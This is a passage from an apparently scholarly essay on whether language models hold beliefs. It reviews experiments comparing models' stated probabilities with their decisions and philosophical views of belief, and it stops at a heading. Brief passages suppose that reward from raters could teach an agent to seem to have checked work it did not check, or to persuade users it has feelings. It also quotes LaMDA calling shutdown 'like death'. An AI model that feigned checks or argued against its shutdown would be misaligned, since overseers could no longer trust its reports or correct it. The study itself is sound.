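The penalty depends only on the probabilities of choosing each option. It might be high for an agent that always makes the same choice, for example, or for one that departs from a default habit. Under one standard penalty, the probability that a doctor treats a patient is 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is how much better treating is than not treating. If needless treatment does 1 unit of harm and untreated illness does 9, then D = 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, where p is the patient's risk of illness. This doctor treats 50% of patients with a 10% risk, 73% of those with a 20% risk and 88% of those with a 30% risk.

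The chooser may value the possible results in almost any way. It might hate giving needless treatment, or even prefer to get the diagnosis wrong. But the value it gives an action can depend only on the action and on whether the patient is really ill, not on other details in the description. So if it thinks two patients are equally likely to be ill, it will treat them with the same probability, whatever its values are. The researchers can therefore test the model's statements without knowing its values.

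The restriction on values is necessary because, without it, a chooser could value doing whatever the model did for each description, and any behaviour would fit. But the restriction can lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose a doctor sincerely gives two patients the same risk and treats only the older one, because she thinks older patients have more to lose. If older patients turn out to be ill more often than she thought, her choices will seem to reflect knowledge that she withheld from her statements. Yamin and colleagues accept this risk of error because their data cannot distinguish such a preference from a belief about who is ill.

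### What the statement leaves out

The first condition is that the stated probability must include everything about the patient's condition that the choice reveals. Suppose a model states a 60% risk of illness for each of 100 patients, and 60 of them turn out to be ill. The forecast is right for the group as a whole. But the model treats 50 of the patients, of whom 35 (70%) are ill, and leaves the other 50 untreated, of whom 25 (50%) are ill. Something in the descriptions helped the model pick out the patients who were more likely to be ill, and its stated 60% left that information out.

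The condition doesn't require the stated probability to be accurate. If only 30 of the 100 patients had been ill, 15 in each group, the model would still have met the condition. The model could have been acting on a mistaken belief that it had honestly reported.

The researchers measure how much the stated probability leaves out by comparing two predictions of who is ill, one from the stated probability alone and one that also uses the choice. In the example, predicting 60% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.24. Using the choices to predict 70% for treated patients and 50% for the rest lowers the error to 0.23, a reduction of about 4%.

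### How choices must shift

The second condition is that choices must move in a consistent order as the stated probability rises. With two options this is simple, since the share of patients the model treats should go steadily up or steadily down. (It would go down for a chooser who wanted to treat the healthy.)

In the experiments, the model could also decline to diagnose. A sensible model might decline rarely when the risk is low, often when it is middling, and rarely again when it is high. To allow for this, the researchers score each option by how much more it is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. As the stated probability of illness rises, options with higher scores gain expected value relative to the others, so the average score of the model's choices should rise too.

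Suppose the numbers are 0 for "healthy", 0.5 for declining and 1 for "ill":

| Stated risk | "Healthy" | Declines | "Ill" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.9 |

This model meets the condition because the average always rises, even though the share of cases in which the model declines rises and then falls. Nobody knows the model's real values, so the researchers search for a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that puts the averages in order. They choose the set whose smallest step up is largest, and here that step is 0.4. If even the best set includes a step down, no nearly rational chooser with those beliefs would have made the choices.

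### What passing would show

Neither condition is enough alone. A model that stated random numbers and chose at random would meet the first condition, because its choices would reveal nothing about the patients. A model could meet the second condition and still pick out the sicker patients at every level of stated risk.

Yamin and colleagues prove that the data meet both conditions if and only if some nearly rational chooser who holds the stated probabilities as beliefs would produce exactly the same data. To prove that such a chooser exists whenever the conditions are met, they slightly relax the mathematical requirement on the cost. If the data meet both conditions, further analysis of the same statements, choices and outcomes therefore can't distinguish the model from that chooser unless researchers assume something about the model's preferences.

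Passing still doesn't prove that the model holds the beliefs it states. A doctor might treat patients when she thinks their risk of illness is above 40%, but always state half the risk she believes. She would pass, because her statements contain the same information as honest ones and she treats the patients with the highest stated risks. An observer would take her for an honest doctor who treats above a 20% risk, and would conclude that she thinks untreated illness is four times as bad as needless treatment, when she actually thinks it is one and a half times as bad.

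Economists face the same difficulty with people's bets. Someone who thinks rain is 25% likely, but values a pound three times as much on a rainy day as on a dry one, will bet like someone who thinks rain is 50% likely and values a pound equally on both days. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that the same choices can fit any degree of belief if the value of money may depend on which possibility is true. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) gives medical decisions as one case where values do depend on which possibility is true. Yamin and colleagues' method can therefore reject a stated probability, but it cannot identify the true one from the choices.

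### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used four diagnostic tasks. Two used real patient records, for heart disease and diabetes. The other two used networks of probabilities that a pediatrics expert had built, for fever and for crying babies who might have colic. Each task had 200 cases, and they repeated their questions five times. They tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, for a total of 16 model-task pairings.

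The first condition failed in all 16. In each, the choice and the patient's true state still shared information once the stated probability was known, by a statistical measure that was reliably above zero. Correcting the stated probabilities to match how often patients were really ill did not remove the failures, so simple overconfidence or underconfidence does not explain them.

The table gives the size of the failures, measured as the share of prediction error that knowing the choice removed. It also gives the results for the second condition.

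| | Error removed, average of four tasks | Tasks with choices strictly in order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 |

The figures for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are close to the 4% in the example with 100 patients. Llama's average corresponds to a much wider gap, where about 79% of treated patients are ill compared with 41% of untreated ones. Its worst result was on diabetes, where knowing the choice removed about 30% of the error.

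The results vary more between tasks than the averages suggest. For DeepSeek R1, knowing the choice reduced prediction error by 22% on heart disease but made predictions slightly worse on crying. Knowing the choice clearly improved predictions in only eight of the 16 pairings. The first condition may fail in all of them, but in many cases the missing information was of little use for predicting the illness.

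The second condition held strictly in nine pairings. In six more, the data were compatible with choices that never reversed direction but sometimes stayed the same as the stated probability rose. Only Llama on fever clearly violated the condition, and only slightly, with a drop of about 0.01 in the best-fitting numbers. On crying, Llama's choices followed its stated probabilities in a clearer order than any other model's on any task, but its statements also left out the most information by the statistical measure. A model's choices can therefore follow its stated probability closely even when that probability leaves out much of the model's information.

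The diabetes results need some caution. For every model except Llama, knowing the choice hardly helped to predict who was ill, and no model's choices shifted strictly in order. The first result looks like a success, but a model that made nearly the same choice for every patient would produce both results, and its choices would be little evidence of its beliefs.

Part of the missing information may also come from variation in the models' answers. When the researchers repeated the same question, stated probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Because a single answer is such a noisy measure, a choice made in another conversation would usually add information to the stated probability even if the model were sincere. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reduce this problem by estimating one degree of belief from many answers,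 and find little missing information in highly capable models.

A more basic worry is that the decisions may not have been actions. The model had to state whether it could decide, and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the patient was likely to have the illness. That is close to asking for the probability again in a coarser form. If the yes-or-no answer agrees with the stated probability, this shows that the model's statements are consistent, which is weaker evidence of belief than agreement between a statement and an attempt to bring something about. The same analysis would give stronger evidence if it were applied to an agent that used a tool to order a treatment or a scan.

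### Probabilities that do not fit together

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model does not know whether a patient is obese. It says there is a 40% chance that the patient is, and that the risk of diabetes is 50% if so and 20% if not. Its overall risk should then be:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32

If the model gives 45% when asked directly for the overall risk, its probabilities are inconsistent. The models typically made much larger errors of this kind than an ordinary statistical program trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently best, and models that did well on the tests of choices did not necessarily do well on this one.

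A model can have either kind of coherence without the other, because one relates its statements to its choices and the other relates its statements to each other. If a model says 45% and makes every decision about the patient as someone who believed 45% would, it is acting on what it says, even if other numbers it gives imply 32%. People are often inconsistent in the same way, since few of us check our opinions about a whole against our opinions about its parts. Conversely, a model could use a textbook formula to give perfectly consistent probabilities when asked, but base its decisions on details that the formula ignores.

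Consistency also depends on how researchers ask. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the probabilities a model states in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 1. Stronger models mostly follow the rules within a single conversation. But there, a model can read its earlier numbers and choose new ones to match, so the consistency may come from the transcript rather than from a belief the model already had before the questions.

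Another check is to reword the question. When the researchers told the models that their answers would be scored by squared error, the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did when the question was repeated unchanged. Llama's changed by about 22 percentage points, more than twice its usual variation, so it is hard to say which of its answers should count as its stated belief.

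### Standards for a belief inside the model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein look for beliefs in a model's activations. They propose four standards for a pattern of activations that seems to mark sentences as true or false, and a pattern can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the sentences it marks as true are mostly true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know.
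- Coherence: it gives consistent answers for logically related sentences and for different wordings of the same claim.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject.
- Use: the model relies on it, as a believer would, to decide what to output.

They argue that no single standard is enough. In earlier work, they examined probes that had identified true sentences with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe could be about as consistent as one that tracked truth.

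Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing whether a model uses a pattern of activations by changing the pattern and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, the model should recommend something else, such as holding up a newspaper.

Yamin and colleagues present their method as a way of putting the standard of use into practice, but it tests something weaker. They compare the probability a model states in one conversation with the choice it makes in another, without changing the stated probability to see whether the choice changes. If the two agree, the most likely reason is that both depend on the same assessment of the patient, and the method does not show what that assessment is or where the model stores it. The method's advantage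 is that anyone can apply it to a model whose activations are secret.

The experiments test the other standards only in part. The check on the risk of diabetes tests coherence, and the large differences between heart disease and fever suggest that a stated probability is a better guide on some subjects than on others. The two conditions do not require accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein require some accuracy because they want beliefs to explain why models succeed, whereas Yamin and colleagues want to know whether a model means what it says, which it can do even when what it says is false.

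Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in language models, because the models only produced text, did not plan far ahead, could not collect on a bet, and had no clear preferences. Some of these reasons have weakened now that models work as agents, and the proof by Yamin and colleagues shows that researchers can test a stated belief without first learning the model's preferences. But Herrmann and Levinstein are still right that predicting what a model will do requires knowing its goals as well as its beliefs, since an honest model can use true beliefs to inform people and a dishonest one can use them to deceive.

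### What watching an agent cannot settle

An observer may be unable to tell what an agent believes, even if the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent understands its surroundings well. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of causes and effects. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the results of its actions in the conditions where the observer has seen it act, and ask what the observer can infer about its behaviour in new conditions.

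In their main example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and only two of them have healthy blood pressure. Among those two, both kinds recover with B but only one recovers with A. Now suppose doctors give everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Nobody has seen how the other three kinds of patient respond to A or B in that condition, so the system could believe either of two things:

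| The system's internal model | Recover with A | Recover with B | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

Both internal models fit everything the observer has seen, including how often patients recover with each treatment before the second drug. The observer can infer only that, in the system's internal model, B's advantage over A is between −40 and +80 percentage points. This range is narrower than the −100 to +100 possible before any observation, but it doesn't rule out either choice.

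Bellot and colleagues give a formula for when an observer can rule out an action. Observing the agent in more kinds of conditions helps, because each one rules out some internal models. The observer can rule out nothing from past behaviour if they know only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, or if the agent's real goal may be completely unrelated to the one they have been measuring. Even in familiar conditions, behaviour alone can't reveal some beliefs. For example, it can never show whether an agent thinks it would have achieved the same result had the patient been of a different sex, because that belief concerns something that did not happen.

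These limits also apply to the tests on stated probabilities. A language model that passes on one group of patients has been shown to pass only for similar patients, and two models with identical results could differ on patients who take a second drug. But researchers can also ask a language model what it expects. The two internal models in the example would lead to different answers to "How likely is this patient to recover with B after taking the second drug?" Researchers could ask that question before the second drug comes into use, then check whether the system's choices for the new patients fit its answers.

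## How closely models' choices match their statements

Several research groups have compared what models say with what they then choose, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that models bet against their own forecasts, while others found that models' choices fit their stated probabilities almost perfectly. How often researchers find a report-action mismatch, meaning any case in which a system's choices do not fit what it says, depends heavily on how they ask.

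### Betting against a forecast

Pal and colleagues found only a loose link between seven models' confidence and their use of a search tool. They also asked the same models to bet, first on a fair coin. Each model had $100 and saw a market price that implied either a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. A player should bet on heads at 25%, because heads is underpriced, and on tails at 75%. Six of the seven models always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and the two Gemini 2.5 models also bet exactly the right amount.

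The researchers then used real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They asked each model for its own forecast, then showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. The models now often took the wrong side given their own forecasts. Bets were consistent with forecasts at most 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models bet the wrong way more often than not. Still, the models' bets weren't random, since they mostly stayed on the same sides when the researchers changed the goal from maximising expected winnings to a more cautious one.

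The market's probability is itself evidence, so a model might sensibly revise its estimate on seeing it, but moving only part of the way towards the market wouldn't justify switching sides. For example, if a model estimates an event's probability at 60%, sees a market probability of 75% and moves to 70%, it should still treat the event as overpriced and bet against it.

Models may also misunderstand how betting works, which could explain more of the mismatch. In the same example, a model might ignore the price and bet on the event simply because it thinks the event will probably happen. The coin test could not have detected this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely than the other. A model that made this mistake would really hold its forecast but bet badly on it.

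### Giving way to a user

Pal and colleagues also tested what models do when a user tells them their answer is wrong. A model that acts on its confidence should drop its answer more often when it is less sure. They used questions about code, general facts, science and arithmetic, and scored each model from −1 to +1, as they had with the search tool.

Most scores were moderately positive. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored clearly higher than the rest, although they had done badly at betting, so the same model can act on its confidence in one situation and not in another. The Gemini models scored no higher than much smaller ones. Asking the three open models to state their confidence at the end of each answer raised their scores by about 0.19 on one measure.

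When a chatbot gives way to a user who disagrees with it, the change is hard to interpret, because developers train chatbots to be agreeable. A waiter who is sure that a customer ordered the soup may still apologise and bring the salad.

### Declining to answer when mistakes are costly

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a scoring rule with each question. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining to answer scored 0. The model also had to state its confidence. If it is right with probability c, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so it should answer only when c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point, 91% when it loses 10 and 99% when it loses 100.

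The models answered nearly every question, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so they did not express more caution either. The table shows results for four of the ten models on 128 very hard exam questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% |
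| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% |

An overconfident model can score well in the last column. A model that reported 100% confidence in every answer, and answered every question, would score perfectly. GPT-5 mini did worse than Gemini partly because it reported lower confidence. Those reports were still useful, since all ten models lost fewer points when the researchers made the decisions for them by applying the formula to their stated confidence.

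The instructions may have contributed to this result because they included the phrase "provide your best answer", which could be read as a request to answer every time. A second version instructed the model to use its confidence and to decline if it was not confident enough. That version kept the phrase, and the results were almost the same.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline, and warned in the instructions that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

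GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, mostly those on which it had been less confident before. A rise of 10 percentage points in its earlier confidence lowered its chance of declining by about 12 points, and it was about equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was 77%. Confidence predicted its choices far better than the difficulty or wording of the question, which suggests it wasn't just following a simple rule such as declining anything that looks obscure. The confidence models stated in words also helped predict when they would decline.

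The researchers also shifted the activations of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, along a direction meant to represent confidence. Depending on which way they shifted them, the model declined from 66.5% to 7% of the questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they found the direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to declining with questions where it preferred the answer only slightly. The direction may therefore partly represent the inclination to decline, and changing that inclination would naturally change how often the model declines.

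### Taking on work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts to write short programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts and could see the results of its earlier attempts. For each contract, it gave an estimate of its chance of success, then accepted or declined. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could fulfil about half of them.

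Every model was overconfident, but its choices closely matched the chances it stated. For each model, the researchers looked for a cut-off in the stated chance above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them, and let the cut-off vary with how much money the model had made so far. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions. They also suggest how much more weight the models gave to losses than to gains. A model that accepts only when it states a chance of success above 70% treats a $1 loss as about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as important as a $1 gain. All the models gave losses at least somewhat more weight than gains.

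Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, which is the ideal number. Its stated chances of success fell much less and stayed too high. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to a strong aversion to risk. The model may instead have lost confidence after its failures without fully reporting it. Their method can't distinguish these explanations because it infers the model's attitude to risk by assuming that the stated chances are sincere.

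### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases of each of three problems: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. They asked a model 16 separate questions about each case rather than treat any single answer as the model's belief. In three of the questions they asked how likely something was, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision.

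Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets of three. For example, one question might be an instruction to act if the probability of an event is above 20%, another a bet that wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, and the third a decision in which missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who wants the best average result should act whenever the probability is above 20% in all three.

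The researchers then tried to use one number between 0 and 1 to explain all of a model's answers about a case. A single number could encode any set of answers if there were no limits on how the two were related, so they required each decision to become steadily more likely as the number rose. They estimated the number from the model's answers to the three probability questions and used it to predict the decisions. They then estimated it from the decisions and used it to predict the answers to the probability questions.

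The researchers scored the predictions by concordance, which is roughly how often a prediction puts two cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weak models scored much lower. The predictions for strong models stayed accurate even for a type of decision and a subject that the researchers had left out when fitting their formula. Adding a second number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

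For the best models, the answer to one plain question about the probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' decisions also varied with the inferred probability, but they often acted at the wrong threshold. Many required a higher probability to act when the question described the action as a bet. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study.

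### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from whether the model can see its stated probability when it decides. Barkan and colleagues' models gave a probability and a decision in the same reply, so they could base the decision on the number they had written. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They gave models evidence for which the correct probability was known and told them the penalty for each mistake. A small model, Qwen3-8B, made better decisions when its stated probability was still in the conversation than when the researchers asked for the decision separately, even though the probabilities were the same in both cases.

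A model's choice can also differ from its stated probability because the two come from separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case along several different lines, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. Suppose a model reasons its way to 40% in one conversation and to 60% in another, where it chooses to treat the patient. The choice may not fit the 40%, even though each conversation could be consistent. If beliefs belong to the virtual instance, as Chalmers suggests, the two instances have disagreed, but neither has acted against its own belief.

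Some mismatches are miscalculations. On Sun and colleagues' easiest problems, GPT-5.5 made the best decision at every level of cost when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it often failed to do so. Even when the researchers supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose an action that didn't fit that probability 10% to 13% of the time. Most of Pal and colleagues' models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. But reasoning doesn't remove every mismatch, since two of the models that ignored Wang and colleagues' penalties were reasoning models.

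The studies also set different standards. A model that kept to GPT-4o's rough cut-off of 77%, whatever the penalty for a mistake, would do very well on Kumaran and colleagues' first test, because its choices would follow its confidence. It would fail Wang and colleagues' test, because it should have raised its cut-off to 91% or 99%. Concordance would not reveal this failure either, since it measures the order of the cases and not where the model sets its cut-off.

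The order matters more for the question of belief, because where a model sets its threshold also depends on its goals. Wang and colleagues could tell a model that it would lose 100 points for a mistake, but that may not have made it care about points. Sun and colleagues cite further work by Yamin's group, which found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies. Ignoring a penalty is therefore better evidence about a model's goals than about whether it believes its stated confidence.

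### Longer tasks

Nearly all of these choices are single answers. Smolin and Wilder name this as a limit of their study, and it is a serious one for agents, which may take hundreds of steps before anyone can tell whether they chose well. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that several actions may be right at each step of a long task, so a researcher often can't say which one an agent should take at a given level of confidence. The paper compares the confidence an agent states at each step with whether the whole task succeeds. This measures how accurate the stated confidence is, but not whether the agent acts on it.

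Barkan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 499 real programming problems. After every tool call, up to a limit of 70, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. However, the models never had to make a decision that depended on these estimates. The researchers could have let them hand a problem back for a small fee, and checked whether they did so when their stated chance of success fell low enough.

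The evidence that models' choices match their statements is weaker for series of choices than for single ones. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played people in different economic circumstances in simulated gambling sessions. The risk scores it gave did not predict the size of its bets as they would have if its statements and choices were consistent. Because it was playing a role, both the scores and the bets may show only how it predicted such a person would behave.

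In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed agents as they reasoned about moves in grid worlds. The agents reported less uncertainty as they got close to choosing a move. But individual changes in their apparent beliefs did not consistently explain changes in which move they favoured.

### People whose actions and words diverge

A mismatch between what a model says and what it chooses doesn't by itself show that the model has no beliefs, because people's actions and words often differ too. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that economists have long found differences between what people say they prefer and what they choose.

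The philosopher Tamar Gendler discusses a glass walkway that juts out over the Grand Canyon. Visitors step onto it because they are sure it will hold them, and then tremble. Gendler concludes that they do believe it is safe, and that the trembling comes from a more automatic response to the sight of the drop, which she calls an "alief".

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that some people are in between believing something and not believing it. One of his examples is a professor who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent and can defend the claim well, but is regularly surprised when a Black student says something clever. In his view, she has some of the dispositions of a person who believes the claim and lacks others, and once we have described them, there is no further fact about whether she "really" believes it.

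The mismatch is more widespread in the professor's case than in the visitor's. The visitor's fear affects only a few reactions, and the visitor would still bet on the walkway's safety and recommend it to friends. The professor's doubts affect whom she calls on, what she expects of an essay and how she explains a good exam result.

Researchers could look for the same difference in models. A model might say it is 60% sure of an answer but give the answer despite a heavy penalty for being wrong. If it also bets less on that answer, and checks it before others when it has time to check only a few, then its readiness to answer resembles the visitor's trembling and may be a strong habit from training. If the 60% makes no difference to anything else the model does, there is little reason to call it a degree of belief.

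### Whether agreement comes cheaply

Agreement between a model's statements and choices can also be misleading evidence of belief. A weather station might display the chance of rain and close a greenhouse roof whenever that chance is above 60%. The display and the roof would always agree, because an engineer connected both to the same calculation. A sceptic could see a language model in the same way. The description of a frail patient makes a high number likely when the model is asked for a probability, and makes "yes" likely when it is asked whether to order a test. One system produces both answers from the same description, so we should expect them to be related.

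This is a strong objection to relying on rough agreement, especially when the number and the decision appear in the same reply, as in the contract experiment. Smolin and Wilder's results are harder to explain this way. To act correctly at 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%, in separate conversations and under three different descriptions of the stakes, a model needs something more finely graded than an impression that the patient sounds ill. Weak models also learned from huge amounts of human text, but they did not do this.

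However, developers can train a model's choices to match its statements. Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B first for stating an accurate probability and then, in the same conversation, for making the decision that fitted it. Its decisions improved a great deal in tests that used this format, but less when the researchers asked for the decision separately. The model seems to have learned, in part, to apply a rule to the probability it had stated.

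Rewarding the model only for good decisions improved its decisions but barely improved its stated probabilities. The probabilities it would have stated evidently did not guide its better decisions. A researcher who knows nothing about a model's training should therefore give more weight to agreement between its choices and statements in formats its developers are unlikely to have rewarded.

A critic can still say that a model that passes all these tests has no beliefs, just as a very elaborate weather station has none. Agreement between a model's statements and its choices can show that a stated probability is a good guide to what the model will choose. That may be enough for an interpretationist to credit the model with beliefs, but not for a representationalist.

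### Belief by degrees

Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) suggests treating belief in models as a matter of degree, as Starzak and Newen do for animals. He points out that human beliefs already vary widely. People hold religious and political beliefs for years, with strong feelings and often as part of their identity, while a belief about where one's glasses are can come and go within a minute.

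Some states are hard to classify. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often don't fit this in with the rest of what they believe, for example by working out who made the switch and why. The philosopher Andy Egan proposes that such delusions are halfway between belief and imagination. Shevlin adopts Egan's idea that a state can be more or less like a typical belief in several respects, including how it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other information, and how much feeling comes with it.

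How closely a state resembles a belief is different from how confident the person is. A forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely has an ordinary belief with moderate confidence. A person with Capgras delusion may be completely certain but in a state that is only partly like a belief.

Shevlin's proposal fits the experimental results better than a simple yes or no to whether models have beliefs. In one-off decisions, the strongest models' stated probabilities do much of what a degree of belief should do. In other respects, their states are less like typical human beliefs. For example, what a model learns from a user usually lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the software saves it. No single score can capture all this, so a concordance of 0.9 does not measure how close a model is to having beliefs.

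One objection is that almost anything will get some score on such a scale. Dennett observed that we can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and has beliefs about how to do so. Shevlin replies that the computer's states concern only chess, whereas a language model's states cover nearly every subject people write about, can combine to produce new ideas, and can guide an agent's actions in the world. The weather station would score lower still, since its one number only changes a display and moves a roof.

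Other philosophers object that belief is a particular kind of psychological state, not a position on a scale. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, for example, hold that beliefs form automatically, cause discomfort when evidence contradicts them, and grow stronger over time if left alone. Language models probably don't meet these conditions. Shevlin answers that such features may be specific to human belief, just as one type of light-sensitive cell is typical of vertebrate eyes while insects see with another. He leaves open whether human and model states have enough in common to form one wider kind, as the two types of eye do.

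## The gaming problem: agents trained on records of human behaviour

Developers train language model agents on records of what people say and do, so a likeness between an agent and a person with beliefs may show only that the training worked. By contrast, when an insect's eye and a human eye serve the same function, their likeness is informative because nobody built one to resemble the other.

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch (2023) call this the gaming problem in their Aeon essay "What Has Feelings?", which is about sentience, the capacity to feel. Their main example is the Google chatbot LaMDA. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine leaked a conversation in which LaMDA described being turned off as "exactly like death for me". From a person, this would be good evidence of fear. But LaMDA had learned from a vast amount of human text, including many convincing descriptions of fear, and its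 developers had designed it to reply much as a person would. We should expect such a system to talk about fear whether or not it feels afraid or intends to deceive anyone.

Actions can lose their value as evidence in the same way. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors. When someone presses on it, the robot registers the pressure and its face displays the expression of pain a person would typically have. Nobody thinks this is enough for the robot to feel pain.

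Scientists look for many signs of pain in animals because any single sign is weak evidence. An animal that nurses its wounds, gives up food to avoid a severe shock and prefers a place where it once received a painkiller probably feels pain, because it would be unlikely to do all these things otherwise. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) argues that this strategy fails for a system trained on human records, since the system can learn to reproduce every sign from them. He compares such systems with oil companies that learned the criteria of environmentally friendly investment funds and met them without changing their business. Meeting every criterion might even count against a company, because the list is imperfect and an honest company would probably miss a few items.

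### The same argument about belief

Andrews and Birch were not writing about belief, but their argument carries over:

1. Behaviour is evidence of belief only if it is more likely in a system with beliefs than in a system without them.
2. Developers train agents on records of people, who act on beliefs.
3. This training makes an agent act as a believer would, whether or not the agent has beliefs.
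4. So an agent's belief-like behaviour is about as likely without beliefs as with them.
5. So that behaviour is little or no evidence that the agent has beliefs.

The conclusion is about evidence, so agents may still have beliefs, just as a student who has seen the answers to an exam may still know the subject.

Few people would dispute the rule about evidence, which Palminteri and Wu (2026) apply to consciousness in *Beyond computational equivalence*. Until recently only conscious beings could hold a full conversation, so conversation was strong evidence of consciousness. The spread of language models has weakened that evidence. Palminteri and Wu still think behaviour is the right place to look for consciousness, but they accept that gaming makes it hard to find behaviour that settles whether something is conscious.

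The argument depends mostly on the claim that training produces belief-like behaviour whether or not the agent has beliefs. This claim is more plausible for some kinds of training than for others.

### Where an agent's behaviour comes from

Much of a language model's training data is text that describes what people do. Programmers, for example, write online about looking for a function in one file, not finding it, and searching the rest of the project. A model trained on such accounts will tend to search more widely when it doesn't find something in the first place it looks. This strongly supports the gaming objection for common situations, but less so for unusual ones, which few people have described.

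Developers can also record people at work on computers and train a model to produce each person's next click or command. These recordings can teach an agent to act as if it knew something it doesn't. Suppose a programmer looking for a function opens the right file at once because she wrote it last week, though nothing on her screen showed where the function was. A model trained on many such recordings may learn to open a plausible file without hesitation, as if it believed the function was there, although it has no information about where the function is.

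The third source is reward for completing tasks. If an agent's repair makes a program pass its tests, training makes the actions that led there more likely, whether or not a person would have taken them. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel doesn't count AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a mimic, because it learned largely by playing against itself and was trained to win rather than to resemble human players. He expects the argument from mimicry to lose its force if success in the world comes to shape AI systems more than resemblance to people does. He still finds the argument persuasive for current language models, because he thinks their training on human text best explains their humanlike outputs.

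The case for belief may be better than the case for consciousness. Rewarding an agent for writing a working program doesn't reward it for seeming like a person. But training with rewards normally starts from a model that has learned from text, and it strengthens things the model sometimes does anyway. Developers could find out how much each kind of training contributes by giving the model the same task before and after it is trained with rewards. If the earlier version already searches elsewhere when a file lacks a function it needs, it may have learned to do so from text. If only the later version does, imitation is a weaker explanation.

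The kind of reward matters too. Andrews and Birch point out that a system rewarded for satisfying its users might do well by persuading them that it has feelings. An agent rewarded by human raters could likewise learn to appear to have checked its work.

Even an ability that does not come from imitation may be a habit, as a rat's lever pressing can be. For such an ability, the gaming problem becomes the older problem of telling whether an animal acts from habit or from belief, and psychologists have tests for that.

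### Why animals are different

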